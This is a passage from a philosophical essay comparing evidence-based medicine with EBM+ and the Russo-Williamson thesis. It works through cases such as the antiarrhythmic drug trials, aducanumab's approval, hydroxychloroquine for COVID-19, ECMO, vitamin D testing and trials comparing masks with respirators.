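Holman reads the antiarrhythmic case very differently from Howick. Bernard Lown, the cardiologist who championed the suppression of extra beats, wanted to treat only the most severe cases, which would have excluded nearly 85% of the patients whom manufacturers hoped to reach. The company 3M persuaded the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a wider use. Industry-funded researchers convened a conference at which experts accepted extra beats as a surrogate for death. After CAST, sales of mexiletine, a similar drug that the trial hadn't included, rose by 45% in a year. If doctors had been prescribing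 because of the mechanism, they should have grown wary of mexiletine too, so Holman concludes that marketing influenced them more than the theory did.

In *Against Evidential Pluralism in Pharmaceutical Regulation*, Sung and Holman (2023) build on this with a distinction that Mattia Andreoletti and David Teira took from law. A *rule* has the form "if two randomised trials show that the drug is safe and effective, approve it". A *standard* leaves the regulator to judge whether the evidence as a whole is sufficient. The EBM+ group's proposal is a standard, because its checklist is followed by an overall judgement. A company that has failed to meet a rule has little left to argue about, but under a standard it can claim that favourable laboratory findings make up for a weak trial.

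Sung and Holman's example is aducanumab, an antibody against Alzheimer's disease. It removes amyloid-beta plaques from the brain, protein deposits that contribute to the disease according to one leading theory. Its maker, Biogen, ran two identically designed trials with nearly 3,300 patients in total. A third of the patients got a placebo, and the rest got a low or a high dose. Biogen halted both trials when an interim analysis suggested that the drug would fail. It then looked at the data again and found an apparent benefit at the high dose in one trial and none in the other.

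Biogen explained the discrepancy by pointing to a few patients in the failed trial who had declined unusually fast, and to subgroups that had improved. It had not planned either analysis in advance. It also submitted a smaller, earlier trial. In that trial, the drug cleared more plaque at higher doses and over longer periods, and patients whose plaques shrank did better on some measures of symptoms. The FDA's outside advisers recommended rejection, with one abstention. The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, through its accelerated approval programme, on condition that Biogen run another trial.

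Sung and Holman see this as EBM+ in practice, because evidence of a mechanism made up for trials that were not sufficient on their own. They published their verdict before anyone knew whether the drug worked and challenged EBM+ supporters to do the same, because any side can easily claim a case as support once the outcome is known. For example, Howick blames the antiarrhythmic disaster on trust in a mechanism, EBM+ writers blame it on too little attention to mechanistic evidence, and Holman blames industry.

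Biogen abandoned aducanumab in January 2024 and ended the follow-up trial without settling whether the drug worked. It said the decision was unrelated to safety or efficacy. By then a similar antibody, lecanemab, had modestly slowed patients' decline in a randomised trial and received full approval. The lecanemab result makes the mechanism more credible, but it doesn't show that aducanumab worked, let alone that the FDA had enough evidence in 2021 to think so.

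Andreoletti and Pérez-González (2024), in *The reliability of evidential pluralism in drug regulation*, argue that the FDA's accelerated approval programme has combined mechanistic and difference-making evidence since it began in 1992. The programme lets a company use a surrogate endpoint for a serious disease if the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit, and the case for that likelihood rests partly on mechanisms. The paper's example of a bad surrogate is fever in pneumonia, since a drug can bring down the fever while the pneumonia continues. Andreoletti and Pérez-González would rather judge a policy by the results of whole regulatory programmes than by single unresolved cases like aducanumab. That seems right, because one drug can succeed or fail for reasons that have little to do with the approval policy.

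In *The feasibility and malleability of EBM+*, Williamson (2020) addresses the worry that the group's assessments depend on subjective choices. He thinks that the two kinds of study compensate for each other's weaknesses and that using both can further reduce the influence of subjectivity. Sung and Holman object that this only restates the original case for combining evidence. Their objection is fair for drug approval, because a company selects which findings to submit, and those may all err in the same direction.

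But companies manipulate trials too. The maker of the painkiller celecoxib ran a year-long study of stomach and bowel complications and published the first six months of results as though they were the whole study. The FDA could see what the company had left out because it had the full data and because trials have a planned length and main outcome. Laboratory research on a drug's mechanism seldom has a comparable plan, so omissions are harder to spot. Holman's argument is strongest on this point, although it supports registered plans and open data as much as it supports trials.

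The critics have also asked EBM+ supporters for cases in which patients would have done better under their proposal. Andrew Park, Daniel Steel and Elicia Maine (2023) concede in an abstract listed in PhilArchive's *Citations of Philosophers on drugs* that supporters had offered no recent example in which neglecting mechanisms led to worse results. They propose the failed introduction of the HIV drug efavirenz in Zimbabwe as one. Landes and Auker-Howlett (2024), in *Current philosophical perspectives on drug approval in the real world*, want all the rival approaches, including EBM, to be assessed on how well they perform in practice.

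### What the failed mechanisms prove

A supporter of the Russo-Williamson thesis can accept every figure in the table. The thesis requires both a correlation and a mechanism, and before these trials nobody had established that the treatments improved survival. A cardiologist who followed Williamson would have waited for CAST, as would one who followed Howick. The failures refute the view that a mechanism is sufficient, which hardly anyone in this debate holds.

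The trials also showed that some of these treatments kill. It is harder to say whether that conclusion needed a mechanism. A mechanism was available for the antiarrhythmic drugs. Studies in the early 1980s had found that the drugs could make heart rhythms worse in roughly 11% of patients, and most of the extra deaths in CAST came from disturbed rhythms. There was no agreed explanation for the harm from beta-carotene in 1996, but the investigators stopped the supplements anyway. This favours Howick only somewhat, because stopping the supplements required less certainty than establishing that they cause cancer.

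EBM+ writers add that the mechanistic evidence was poor to begin with. In a passage that Sung and Holman quote, they say there was little reason to think that reducing extra beats would reduce deaths. Holman's history of the case makes this doubtful. Researchers had checked whether heart damage explained both the extra beats and the deaths, and they found that the link remained after they allowed for it. Recordings from patients who died while wearing heart monitors also showed that an extra beat could set off the fatal rhythm. By the standards of the time, this was respectable evidence for one pathway. But it couldn't show whether the benefit of blocking that pathway would outweigh the harm the drugs were known to do through another. To find that out, someone had to count deaths in comparable groups. Howick's first condition would have given the right answer, but a doctor in 1985 might reasonably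 have believed that the drugs met it.

For beta-carotene and hormone therapy, both the observational correlations and the mechanisms were misleading. These cases therefore count as much against poorly controlled difference-making evidence as against mechanistic reasoning. They support randomisation, which EBM+ supporters also value.

Howick therefore has good reason to warn against treatments supported mainly by a partly understood mechanism, and against assuming that a treatment that improves a surrogate outcome also lengthens life. The failures of mechanistic reasoning give little support to his stronger claim that a good trial can establish a benefit by itself. That claim depends on whether medicine was right to accept treatments that nobody could explain, and on whether flaws in method really explain every positive trial of an absurd treatment. Holman's argument is narrower, since it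 applies where someone with a product to sell chooses the evidence. Sung and Holman concede that EBM+ may be the better guide for a doctor deciding how to treat a single patient.

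## The view that a causal claim needs evidence of both correlation and mechanism

Federica Russo and Jon Williamson published the main rival to Howick's view in 2007. According to the Russo-Williamson thesis, researchers who want to establish a cause in medicine normally have to establish two things:

- The supposed cause and effect are correlated, and remain so after allowing for potential confounders.
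- Some mechanism explains cases of the effect by the cause, and it can account for the correlation.

Williamson stresses that researchers have to establish only that a mechanism *exists*, which they can sometimes do without knowing its details. A treatment that nobody can explain is therefore not automatically a counterexample. The word "normally" allows for cases of overdetermination and cases where the cause or effect is an absence, in which either the correlation or the mechanism seems to be missing.

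"Establish", on the other hand, has a strict sense. A claim is established when researchers may use it as evidence in judging further claims. This requires high confidence that the claim is true and that later findings won't overturn it. An established claim can still turn out to be false. In Williamson's example, researchers had established that stress is the main cause of stomach ulcers, but further work showed that it isn't.

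It may be right to act on a causal claim before anyone has established it, if the measure takes little money or effort or if doing nothing could do great harm. Semmelweis's colleagues could have adopted his antiseptic procedures as a precaution without contradicting the thesis. This answers Howick's objection from that case, but it also means that doctors can't use the thesis alone to decide when to treat.

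### Two types of study, or evidence of two things

In *Mechanistic evidence*, Illari (2011) pointed out that a demand for "both kinds of evidence" is ambiguous. It may mean that researchers need two *types* of evidence, such as a trial and a laboratory experiment, or that they need evidence about two *objects*, a correlation and a mechanism, whatever studies it comes from. A single trial that tracks both deaths and the amount of virus in patients' blood bears on both objects.

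Illari also asks which mechanism the evidence has to be about and how much evidence is enough. Requiring evidence of every step from the tablet to the recovery is a much stronger thesis than requiring good reason to think that some mechanism links them. She concludes that the thesis is true on some readings and false on others, and she defends two of the weaker versions. Williamson's version is about what the evidence must support, so he doesn't require two types of study.

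In *Evidence, Illness, and Causation*, the epidemiologists Fiorentino and Dammann divide mechanistic evidence into evidence of what entities are present and how they are structured, evidence of associations between those entities, and direct evidence of what the entities do. They argue that in medicine the first kind is rarely enough without the second. Much mechanistic evidence is therefore correlational, but on a finer scale, and confounding can distort a correlation between an enzyme and a tumour as it can one between a drug and survival.

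### Why a correlation is not enough

Williamson's main argument starts from the premise that a correlation can have many explanations. Some, such as a small sample or a search through many outcomes, are reasons to doubt that the correlation exists outside the group studied.

Two variables can be genuinely correlated because the supposed effect causes the supposed cause, or without either causing the other. A disease that reduces appetite years before diagnosis could make a poor diet look like its cause. Coeliac disease and HIV both became more common over the same period for unrelated reasons. Variables can also be correlated because their definitions overlap, or because they are mathematically related, as a mean and a variance often are.

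If the treatment causes the outcome, some mechanism links them, so evidence about that mechanism can help distinguish causation from other explanations of the correlation. It may show the direction of causation, which confounders researchers should measure, and whether staff were likely to treat the two groups differently.

This argument shows that mechanistic evidence is useful, but it does not by itself show that researchers must collect it separately. If every cause works through a mechanism, researchers who establish a cause in some other way have also implicitly established that a mechanism exists. Williamson accepts that this can happen.

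### How trials can show that a mechanism exists

He sets out the conditions under which clinical studies alone are enough:

1. There are sufficiently many independent clinical studies.
2. The studies are of sufficient quality, for example large and well-conducted randomised trials.
3. Sufficiently many of them point in the same direction.
4. The correlation they find is large enough.
5. The evidence rules out fishing for outcomes, trends over time and non-causal relationships.
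6. No other evidence suggests that a suitable mechanism is lacking.

"Sufficient" here means enough to establish a genuine correlation and rule out bias and confounding. The only remaining explanations are that the treatment causes the outcome or that the outcome causes the treatment. Either way, some mechanism must connect them. If the treatment came first, it is the cause. The inference isn't deductive, because the conclusion could be false even if all six premises were true.

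On this account, Howick's examples of treatments accepted without a known mechanism don't refute the thesis. Williamson adds that trials rarely meet all the conditions. Among the cancer assessments by the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), he finds perhaps one example, the assessment of mists from strong inorganic acids. But IARC mostly assesses suspected carcinogens, and nobody could ethically expose people to those at random, so the shortage of examples there is weak evidence of how often drug trials meet the conditions.

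### Mobile phones and aristolochic acid

Williamson's main evidence includes two other IARC assessments. The INTERPHONE study, the largest study of mobile phones and cancer that IARC considered, showed a correlation between the highest levels of call time and certain cancers, and a large Swedish study had similar results. The evidence for a mechanism was weak. According to Williamson, the experts in this assessment, published in 2013, thought chance or bias was the most likely explanation, and they neither established causation nor ruled it out.

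We would expect that verdict from people who followed the thesis, but Howick could have reached it too. He also rejects correlations that chance or bias may explain, and he would have asked for better-controlled studies.

Aristolochic acid, a compound in some Chinese medicinal herbs, is a stronger case. In 2002 IARC had observational evidence that herbs containing the acid cause cancer, but only "limited" evidence in humans about the acid itself. Some years later the human evidence was still limited, but the evidence about mechanisms had become strong, and IARC now considered the acid an established carcinogen. Someone who always ranked mechanistic evidence last would find that change hard to justify. Still, the role of the mechanistic evidence was fairly narrow, because there was already evidence against the herbs and the laboratory work helped identify the ingredient responsible.

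IARC's general rules fit the thesis less well. *Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026), which Williamson co-wrote, describes how separate groups of experts rate the human, animal and mechanistic evidence. An exposure can be classed as carcinogenic to humans on limited human evidence if the animal evidence is sufficient and the mechanistic evidence is strong. But sufficient human evidence also puts it in that class, whatever the mechanism group concludes. A supporter of the thesis can reply that human evidence is only "sufficient" once it has excluded bias and confounding, so it also shows that some mechanism exists. On that reading the thesis holds, but IARC doesn't require separate mechanistic studies.

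### Parachutes and an artificial lung

Evidence of a mechanism can also support a correlation. In 2003 Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a joke review pointing out that nobody had tested parachutes in a randomised trial. Williamson takes the example seriously. We understand very well how a parachute slows a fall, and many unsystematic observations of people who fell with and without one show an enormous difference in survival, which the mechanism can clearly account for. He thinks this is enough to establish the correlation, and therefore causation, without a trial.

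He argues that the same was true of extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. Doctors used it to treat newborns with persistent pulmonary hypertension, whose lungs are too immature to put enough oxygen into the blood. Observational studies suggested that ECMO raised their survival from about 20% to about 80%.

Researchers still thought a randomised trial was necessary. At least five followed the observational studies, and babies in the control groups died. In the first trial, the investigators assigned no more babies to the control group after the first one died. Williamson agrees with the philosopher John Worrall that the trials were unnecessary. They made the conclusion more certain, but he thinks doctors already had enough evidence to establish it.

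ECMO is a less clear case than parachutes. The machine oxygenates blood, but the procedure could harm babies in other ways, so knowing the mechanism isn't enough to know that they will survive. Other changes in care could also have contributed to the rise in survival. It is hard to believe they explained all of it, but that judgement depends at least as much on the size of the effect as on the mechanism.

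EBM allows some judgements of this kind. The Oxford levels make an exception for dramatic effects, and some EBM supporters, including Paul Glasziou, have argued that very large effects may make trials unnecessary. Williamson objects that in arguing this they rely on Bradford Hill's viewpoints, which already include mechanisms. He also cites a Cochrane review of ECMO whose authors disregarded all evidence except randomised trials. His criticism of that practice is stronger than his criticism of EBM in principle.

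### Old drugs for new coronaviruses

Most treatments don't have effects of that size. At the start of the covid-19 pandemic, doctors urgently needed to know which existing drugs might help, and by December 2020 researchers had registered 2,302 active randomised trials, 168 of them for the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine. Maziarz and Stencel (2022), in *The failure of drug repurposing for COVID-19*, argue that so many trials would have produced misleading results even if nobody had made a mistake. With the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, 2,000 trials of useless drugs would yield about 100 significant results by chance.

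To work out how far to trust a positive result, they use the formula

P(false | positive) = α(1 − π) / [α(1 − π) + π(1 − β)]

where α is the threshold, π is the share of tested drugs that really work, and 1 − β is the chance that a trial detects a drug that works. They cite a study of 834 drug candidates in which fewer than 2% eventually reached the market in a field of medicine other than the intended one.

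Suppose that 20 of 1,000 repurposed drugs work and each drug gets one trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. The trials would pick out 16 of the working drugs and 49 of the 980 useless ones, so 75% of the positive results would be false. (In a two-sided test, half of the false results would make the drug look harmful. Leaving those out lowers the figure to about 60%.) If laboratory evidence could select candidates so well that 300 of the 1,000 worked, only 13% of the positive results would be false.

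The laboratory evidence for treating COVID-19 with hydroxychloroquine was fairly weak. The drug stopped the virus from infecting kidney cells taken from African green monkeys. A small randomised trial in Wuhan then seemed to confirm the benefit, with pneumonia improving in 80.6% of treated patients and 54.8% of the control group. The FDA authorised emergency use, but larger and better trials found no benefit.

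Researchers later worked out why the monkey cells had been misleading. The virus needs an enzyme called cathepsin L to enter these kidney cells. The enzyme works only in acidic conditions, and hydroxychloroquine makes the compartments where it works less acidic. In human lung cells, the virus uses a different enzyme, TMPRSS2, which doesn't depend on acidity, so the drug can't keep the virus out.

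Maziarz and Stencel conclude that evidence against a mechanism is generally more believable than evidence for one. To predict that a drug will help, one has to know that nothing else in the body will interfere, whereas one broken link is enough to stop a particular mechanism. The lung-cell result ruled out only the antiviral route, so the drug might still have worked in another way, such as by calming the immune system.

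They also claim that a careful assessment of the mechanistic evidence would have stopped the FDA from authorising a useless drug. The lung-cell result wasn't known yet, but the FDA could have asked whether monkey kidney cells were a good guide to human lungs. When it withdrew the authorisation, it cited a randomised trial in which the drug had not helped patients clear the virus.

Aronson, Auker-Howlett and colleagues (2020), in *The use of mechanistic reasoning in assessing coronavirus interventions*, make such an assessment for MERS, an earlier coronavirus disease. Interferon stopped the MERS virus in cell cultures, but only at concentrations that doctors can't reach in patients. Adding a second drug, ribavirin, lowered the necessary concentrations to achievable levels, and infected rhesus macaques showed signs of recovery on the combination. But macaques get only mild MERS, so the experiment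 couldn't show whether the drugs prevented the severe lung damage seen in patients. Marmosets were a better guide because they get a disease much closer to the human one.

Mycophenolic acid stopped the virus in cell cultures more effectively than the combination did, and doctors gave it to some patients. It also suppresses the immune system, and more of the marmosets that received it died. Aronson and colleagues argue that the mistake was to consider one of the drug's mechanisms and ignore another that was already known.

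### How EBM+ assesses mechanisms

Supporters of EBM+ want guideline panels to make these assessments explicitly. Clarke, Gillies and colleagues argued in *Mechanisms and the Evidence Hierarchy* (2013) that evidence of mechanisms complements evidence of correlation and is not inferior to it. The group later set out a procedure for reviewers in *Evaluating Evidence of Mechanisms* (Parkkinen, Wallmann and colleagues, 2018). Reviewers judge a mechanistic study by its methods, how well the researchers carried them out, and how stable the results are. They then combine these judgements into an overall rating of the evidence for the *general mechanistic claim*, which is that some mechanism links the treatment with the outcome and can account for the size of the correlation.

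That claim is broader than any particular hypothesis about a mechanism, such as the one about acidity and hydroxychloroquine. Aronson and colleagues list what would make the case for a particular mechanism strong:

- Ideally, researchers have observed its main features in several relevant types of cell or tissue and in living animals of several species.
- They have shown that strengthening the mechanism has measurable consequences, and so does blocking it.
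- They have done this in different ways, for example with different drugs and by disabling genes.
- The effect varies with the dose, at concentrations that could plausibly occur in the body.

Reviewers assess the evidence for the correlation and the evidence for the mechanism separately, then combine the two judgements. If both the correlation and the mechanism are established, so is the causal claim. A hypothesis about a particular mechanism can be no better established than its weakest part.

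Jones and colleagues illustrate the procedure with Alexandra Trofimov and Williamson's earlier evaluation of pandemic laws requiring face masks. Trofimov and Williamson judged the correlation between the laws and lower infection rates to be established, though some risk of confounding remained. They split the mechanism into two steps. They considered the first, that the laws made more people wear masks, only provisionally established because the studies covered too few countries. They considered the second, that masks reduced infections, established. Under the weakest-part rule, the mechanism as a whole was therefore only provisionally established. But they thought the correlation was strong enough to establish that *some* mechanism existed, and concluded that the laws worked.

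They had also used the mechanistic studies to raise their confidence in the correlation. A single study can legitimately be evidence for both the correlation and the mechanism, but if reviewers also use each claim to support the other, they may count the same evidence twice.

### Whether EBM+ reduces bias

Jones and colleagues use the mask evaluation to respond to Howick, Holman and others, who argue that EBM+ gives companies and opinionated experts more opportunity to manipulate a verdict.

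The best reply from defenders of this view is that reviewers can assess mechanistic studies for bias according to their design. Critics often treat these studies as one low-quality category, although they can have almost any design. Reviewers can use existing checklists and develop new ones for designs that lack them.

They also develop Williamson's earlier point that the two kinds of study make up for each other's weaknesses, arguing that the biases of one kind tend to be independent of the biases of the other. Independence is much less plausible when one company selects the studies of both kinds. Jones and colleagues point out that mechanistic research is often free of industry funding, and that EBM+ reviewers must consider all the relevant studies. But reviewers can't include a study that a company never published.

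Critics also worry that EBM+ requires more judgements than a simple rule about trials. Jones and colleagues reply that EBM+ is stricter, because its reviewers must be confident that further research won't undermine the result, whereas orthodox reviews require only a statistically significant average effect. That description of orthodox reviews is unfair to GRADE, whose users also rate how certain the evidence is.

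IARC's procedures are a better answer. Separate groups rate each kind of evidence, and a fixed table turns their ratings into a classification. IARC publishes the experts' names and declared conflicts of interest in advance, and the public and industry may watch. EBM+ would work much more like a rule if it had these safeguards.

Trofimov and Williamson, who evaluated the evidence on masks, both defend EBM+ and did not search systematically for studies. A Cochrane review of 18 randomised trials had found that masks made little or no difference. They treated it as inconclusive, partly because most of the trials had taken place outside the pandemic and had tested whether masks protect the wearer, not other people. They may well be right, but another review that they counted in favour of masks consisted mostly of observational studies, and its authors had rated most of those at critical risk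 of bias. A sceptic could apply the same procedure to the same studies and reach a different verdict. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown, over a range of cases, that the conclusions of EBM+ are more reliable than orthodox ones.

### Whether the thesis is trivial

If good trials can establish both the correlation and the mechanism, it isn't obvious what the thesis adds to ordinary EBM. Williamson replies that the thesis and EBM still lead to different conclusions in other cases. On his view, doctors could establish without a trial that ECMO works, and strong evidence that no mechanism exists can override a positive trial result.

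That is enough to show that the thesis isn't trivial. But in the cases Howick cares about most, the mechanism contributes very little. In Williamson's inference from trials, the first five premises rule out every explanation except causation in one direction or the other, and the existence of a mechanism then follows from the assumption that every cause has one. As Howick noticed, the trials don't test that assumption, though hardly anyone would deny it for a drug. Mechanisms affect the verdict only through the sixth premise, which requires only that no evidence count against them. When several large, sound trials agree, followers of Howick and of Williamson should usually give the same advice. Their disagreement matters much more when trials are small, conflicting or impossible to run.

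### Whether one kind of evidence is enough

Fiorentino and Dammann accept that evidence of both correlation and mechanism is often sufficient to support a causal claim, but deny that both are necessary. They draw on the philosopher Alex Broadbent, who describes a "black box stance" on which epidemiologists can investigate causes without worrying about the mechanisms behind them. In a passage that Jones and colleagues quote, Broadbent calls the discovery of mechanisms "a good goal, but a lousy method" for finding causes. Hand disinfection prevented childbed fever, and giving up smoking prevents lung disease, whether or not anyone knows the details of the mechanism.

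Illari's distinction removes part of this disagreement. Williamson agrees that one *type of study* can be enough, and he allows that clinical studies sometimes are. That objection would therefore succeed only if the thesis required separate mechanistic studies. To refute Williamson's version, one would need a case in which researchers established a cause while leaving open whether any mechanism existed. Such cases are hard to imagine in medicine. For example, someone who is sure that smoking causes lung cancer can hardly doubt that smoke does something to the lungs.

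Comparative evidence can sometimes establish a treatment's benefit without separate work on its mechanism, but it seems that mechanistic evidence can very rarely do so without a comparison. The drugs that suppressed extra heartbeats had a well-supported mechanism but killed patients, and even the argument for parachutes uses observations of people who fell without one. Fiorentino and Dammann nevertheless want EBM to take mechanistic evidence into account. They suggest that confidence in a causal claim should depend partly on how well a plausible mechanism explains it.

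## The view that trials already depend on mechanistic assumptions

Howick and Williamson disagree about whether a good trial result needs a mechanism to back it up, but both assume that a reviewer can assess the result first and supplement it later. Phyllis Illari and Federica Russo object to this in *Practical Tools for Using Evidence of Mechanisms to Establish Correlations* (2026). As Greenhalgh summarises their argument, researchers must decide which variables to study, and how and when to measure them, before they can find a correlation, and they base those decisions on their beliefs about mechanisms. Evidence of correlation and evidence of mechanisms are therefore "intertwined". Reviewers who rate each kind separately and then combine the ratings will miss the mechanistic assumptions that the trial already depends on.

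Illari and Russo are revising their own earlier work. Both joined Clarke and colleagues in arguing that mechanisms should be considered alongside correlations, and they helped to write the EBM+ grading procedure. Greenhalgh now thinks the "+" in EBM+ is misleading, because mechanistic evidence belongs inside the appraisal of a trial rather than alongside it. However, she is also working with Williamson on a review of face masks, and the plan set out in *Protocol* (Greenhalgh, Helm and colleagues, 2025) is still to combine two streams of evidence.

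### When to treat, and whom

The neural tube, the part of an embryo that becomes the brain and spinal cord, closes by about the 28th day of gestation, often before the woman knows she is pregnant. If it doesn't close properly, the baby may have spina bifida. In the Medical Research Council's Vitamin Study, published in 1991, women therefore started taking folic acid before they conceived and stopped at the 12th week of pregnancy. The trial showed that folic acid helps to prevent neural tube defects.

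Greenhalgh compares this with an imaginary trial, identical except that women start the tablets at their first antenatal visit. By then the neural tube has normally closed or failed to close, and the tablets can't change that. The trial would find no effect, and enrolling more women would only make the estimate of zero more precise. Reviewers might see proper randomisation and a narrow confidence interval, and conclude with high certainty that folic acid doesn't work.

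Tamoxifen raises the same problem about whom to treat. This breast cancer drug acts on the oestrogen receptor, which some tumours hardly express. Suppose, with invented figures, that it cuts recurrences from 40% to 25% in women with receptor-rich tumours and does nothing for the others. If 70% of the women in a trial have receptor-rich tumours, the average reduction will be 10.5 percentage points. That figure understates the benefit for the first group and overstates it for the second, and nobody can tell the groups apart unless the investigators measured the receptor.

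### What a vitamin D test measures

Illari and Russo's main case is vitamin D deficiency. They identify four decisions behind the number a laboratory reports from a blood sample.

- The laboratory has to choose a metabolite. The active form of the vitamin is unstable and rises misleadingly as vitamin D becomes scarce, so laboratories usually measure a different one, 25(OH)D.
- Someone has to decide which concentration counts as deficiency. Most of the studies tabulated in *Vitamin D levels, general health status, and work productivity among healthcare workers* use 20 ng/mL, but one uses 30, and some add a category of severe deficiency below 10.
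- Much of the vitamin in the blood is attached to a binding protein, and the amount of that protein varies. Researchers have to decide whether to count only the part that the body can readily use.
- Several assays are available, including antibody-based tests and mass spectrometry, and they don't all give the same answer.

Differences between vitamin D assays didn't matter when researchers were interested only in bones, but they may now that researchers also link vitamin D to heart disease, cancer and infections.

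Large randomised trials have not consistently found that vitamin D supplements prevent these other diseases in the general population. Most participants in the recent trials already had enough vitamin D, and Roger Bouillon and colleagues, whom Illari and Russo cite, suggest that this may be why. Whether they are right depends on how the vitamin works. If supplements help only people below some threshold, most participants had nothing to gain. If the benefit increases gradually across the whole range of vitamin D levels, they should have gained something, and the null results count against a benefit. *Comparison of LC–MS/MS and CLIA Methods for Vitamin D Measurement* cites observational data that suggest a threshold near 20 ng/mL, but confounding could also produce that pattern, for example if illness keeps people out of the sun.

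A hypothetical example shows how much a threshold would matter. Suppose everyone in a trial has a 10% risk of some disease, and supplements lower it to 8%, but only in the tenth of participants who are deficient. Across the whole trial, the average risk falls from 10% to 9.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the investigators would need about 350,000 people in each group, compared with about 3,200 if they enrolled only deficient people.

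### Masks worn all day or only near patients

In *Mechanisms Matter*, Ratnayake (2026) applies this reasoning to trials that compared surgical masks with N95 respirators, which filter better and fit more closely. Respiratory viruses travel in droplets, which soon fall, and in smaller aerosols, which can stay in the air and spread through a room. If droplets cause most infections, a nurse needs protection mainly when she is close to a sick patient. But if aerosols matter, or if people are infectious before they have symptoms, she may catch the virus at any point in her shift. Investigators who decide when participants should wear a respirator are therefore assuming something about how the virus spreads.

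A 2023 Cochrane review compared masks with respirators using five trials. Each cell of the table gives the figure for surgical masks first. The definitions of illness differ between trials.

| Trial | When participants wore them | Virus confirmed by laboratory test | Illness with respiratory symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario hospitals, 2009 | Within 1 m of feverish patients and in high-risk procedures | Influenza: 2.8%; 1.8% | Not a main outcome |
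| Sydney households, 2009 | In the same room as a sick child | 6.4%; 8.7% | 22.3%; 15.2% |
| Beijing hospitals, 2011 | Whole shift | 2.6%; 1.7% with fit-tested respirators, 1.0% without fit testing | 6.7%; 4.6% and 3.3% |
| Beijing hospitals, 2013 | Masks for the whole shift; respirators for the whole shift or in high-risk procedures only | 3.3%; 2.2% (whole shift), 3.3% (high-risk only) | 17.1%; 7.2% and 11.8% |
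| US outpatient clinics, 2019 | Within 1.83 m of patients with respiratory illness | Influenza: 7.2%; 8.2% | Not a main outcome |

The Ontario and US investigators named droplets as the main route of transmission, told staff to wear their masks or respirators only in risky situations, and found no significant difference. The investigators in Beijing did not specify a main route and included respirators worn for the whole shift, and both of their trials had some significant results. The Sydney trial found none, but by the fifth day fewer than a third of the adults were still wearing their masks or respirators as instructed. Ratnayake infers that the rules about when to wear masks and respirators affected what the trials could find.

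That inference rests on a non-randomised comparison between trials that also differed in country, setting and outcome, and any of these differences could explain the pattern. The 2013 trial is better evidence because it directly compared two ways of using respirators. Staff who wore them for the whole shift had fewer respiratory illnesses than staff who wore them only in high-risk procedures, but they reported their own symptoms and knew what they were wearing. The trial found significant laboratory results for bacteria, and for bacterial and viral infections combined, but not for viruses alone, which were the subject of the Cochrane review. The 2011 trial also complicates the inference, because respirators that had not been tested for fit did better than those that fitted properly, though with so few infections this may have been chance.

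The Cochrane reviewers combined the two respirator groups from the 2013 trial, which removed the comparison that interests Ratnayake. If the groups were the same size, illness rates of 7.2% and 11.8% become a single rate of 9.5%. Ratnayake thinks an analysis of continuous use alone might well have found a significant difference, though she offers no new estimate. Combining the groups was reasonable for some purposes, because the conclusion in the abstract that Greenhalgh and colleagues quote is about respirators "used in routine care", and in many hospitals staff routinely wear them only for high-risk procedures. But the combined rate is little help in judging how well respirators protect people who wear them continuously.

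Ratnayake adds that the standard risk-of-bias checklist can't detect this problem. Its items cover matters such as randomisation and missing data, not whether participants wore their respirators when they were exposed, so the reviewers rated the US trial at low risk of bias on every item and the 2013 trial unclear on two. They also applied the checklist inconsistently. They excused the lack of blinding in the 2013 trial because laboratory tests had confirmed the infections, but rated other trials with laboratory tests at high risk on the same item.

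### Whether the results depend on mechanisms, or only the designs

The null result in the imaginary folic acid trial would be true, because folic acid started at the first antenatal visit doesn't prevent neural tube defects. It would be a mistake to conclude that it doesn't work when taken earlier. The diluted average for tamoxifen is likewise correct for a population with the same mix of tumours. In both cases, knowing the mechanism helps investigators choose a useful question and keeps readers from generalising too far, but the randomised comparison is valid without it.

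A trial can be informative even if the assumptions behind its design are false. The investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial chose their patients according to a mistaken theory about extra heartbeats, but still found that the drugs caused deaths.

Ratnayake's other case, a British trial of 129 patients with treatment-resistant depression, also suggests that a good design doesn't require the right theory. Some patients had 18 months of psychoanalytic therapy on top of their usual treatment. When the therapy ended, their average score on a depression scale was 16.4, against 17.9 for the others, which was not a significant difference. Two years later the scores were 15.9 and 20.1, which was. The investigators had planned the long follow-up partly because psychoanalytic theory predicts delayed benefits. But some cognitive therapists, who have a different theory, also expect such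 patients to need longer treatment. Researchers can measure patients again after two years without deciding which theory is right.

Randomisation gives much less protection when the treatment interferes with the measurement. To check whether people have stopped smoking, researchers can test for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine. People using nicotine patches will test positive even if they have quit, so a trial of patches that relied on cotinine would record people who had quit as smokers, mostly in the treated group. Checkpoint inhibitors cause a similar problem, because immune cells entering a tumour can make it swell temporarily, and this may count as the cancer getting worse under the usual criteria. Such trials would give wrong answers to their investigators' questions, so Greenhalgh's argument applies to the validity of some results, but much less to trials that count deaths.

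Whether the argument defeats EBM+ is less clear. Even if every trial contains mechanistic assumptions, a reviewer can still ask whether the outcome differed between the groups and then why. Greenhalgh is right that the order matters, because a reviewer who leaves the mechanism until last may not notice what the trial could not detect. EBM+ reviewers could fix this by considering the mechanism first, which is a fairly modest change.

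### Whether any null result could be explained away

A positive result in a well-run trial is evidence that the treatment made a difference, whatever theory the investigators held. Null results are harder to interpret, because the treatment may be useless or the trial may have been unable to detect its effect. Knowledge of mechanisms can help distinguish these possibilities, but people can also use it to explain away evidence that a treatment doesn't work.

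*From Routine Supplementation to Targeted Repletion* interprets the null vitamin D trials in light of participants' baseline levels, body fat, the time a disease takes to develop, the formulation and the dose, though it warns readers not to treat most of the links beyond muscle and bone as causal. Any of these five factors might matter, but even if each had only two options, there would be 32 kinds of trial, and a null result in one would leave 31 to try. Grant and Wimalawansa (2026), in *Vitamin D and Health*, go further and argue that drug-style trials are often inappropriate for nutrients and that well-designed observational studies can establish causality. Someone who accepts this has little reason to abandon any claimed benefit because of a trial. The same reasoning would have protected the claimed benefits of hormone replacement therapy from contrary trial results, since they also had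 support from observational studies.

The explanation for the imaginary folic acid trial isn't an excuse of this kind, because there is independent evidence of when the neural tube closes. The explanation also predicts that folic acid will work if women start it earlier, as the 1991 trial found. Similarly, the threshold hypothesis for vitamin D predicts that supplements will help people who are deficient. If a sufficiently large trial in deficient people found no benefit, supporters of the hypothesis should give it up rather than blame the formulation.

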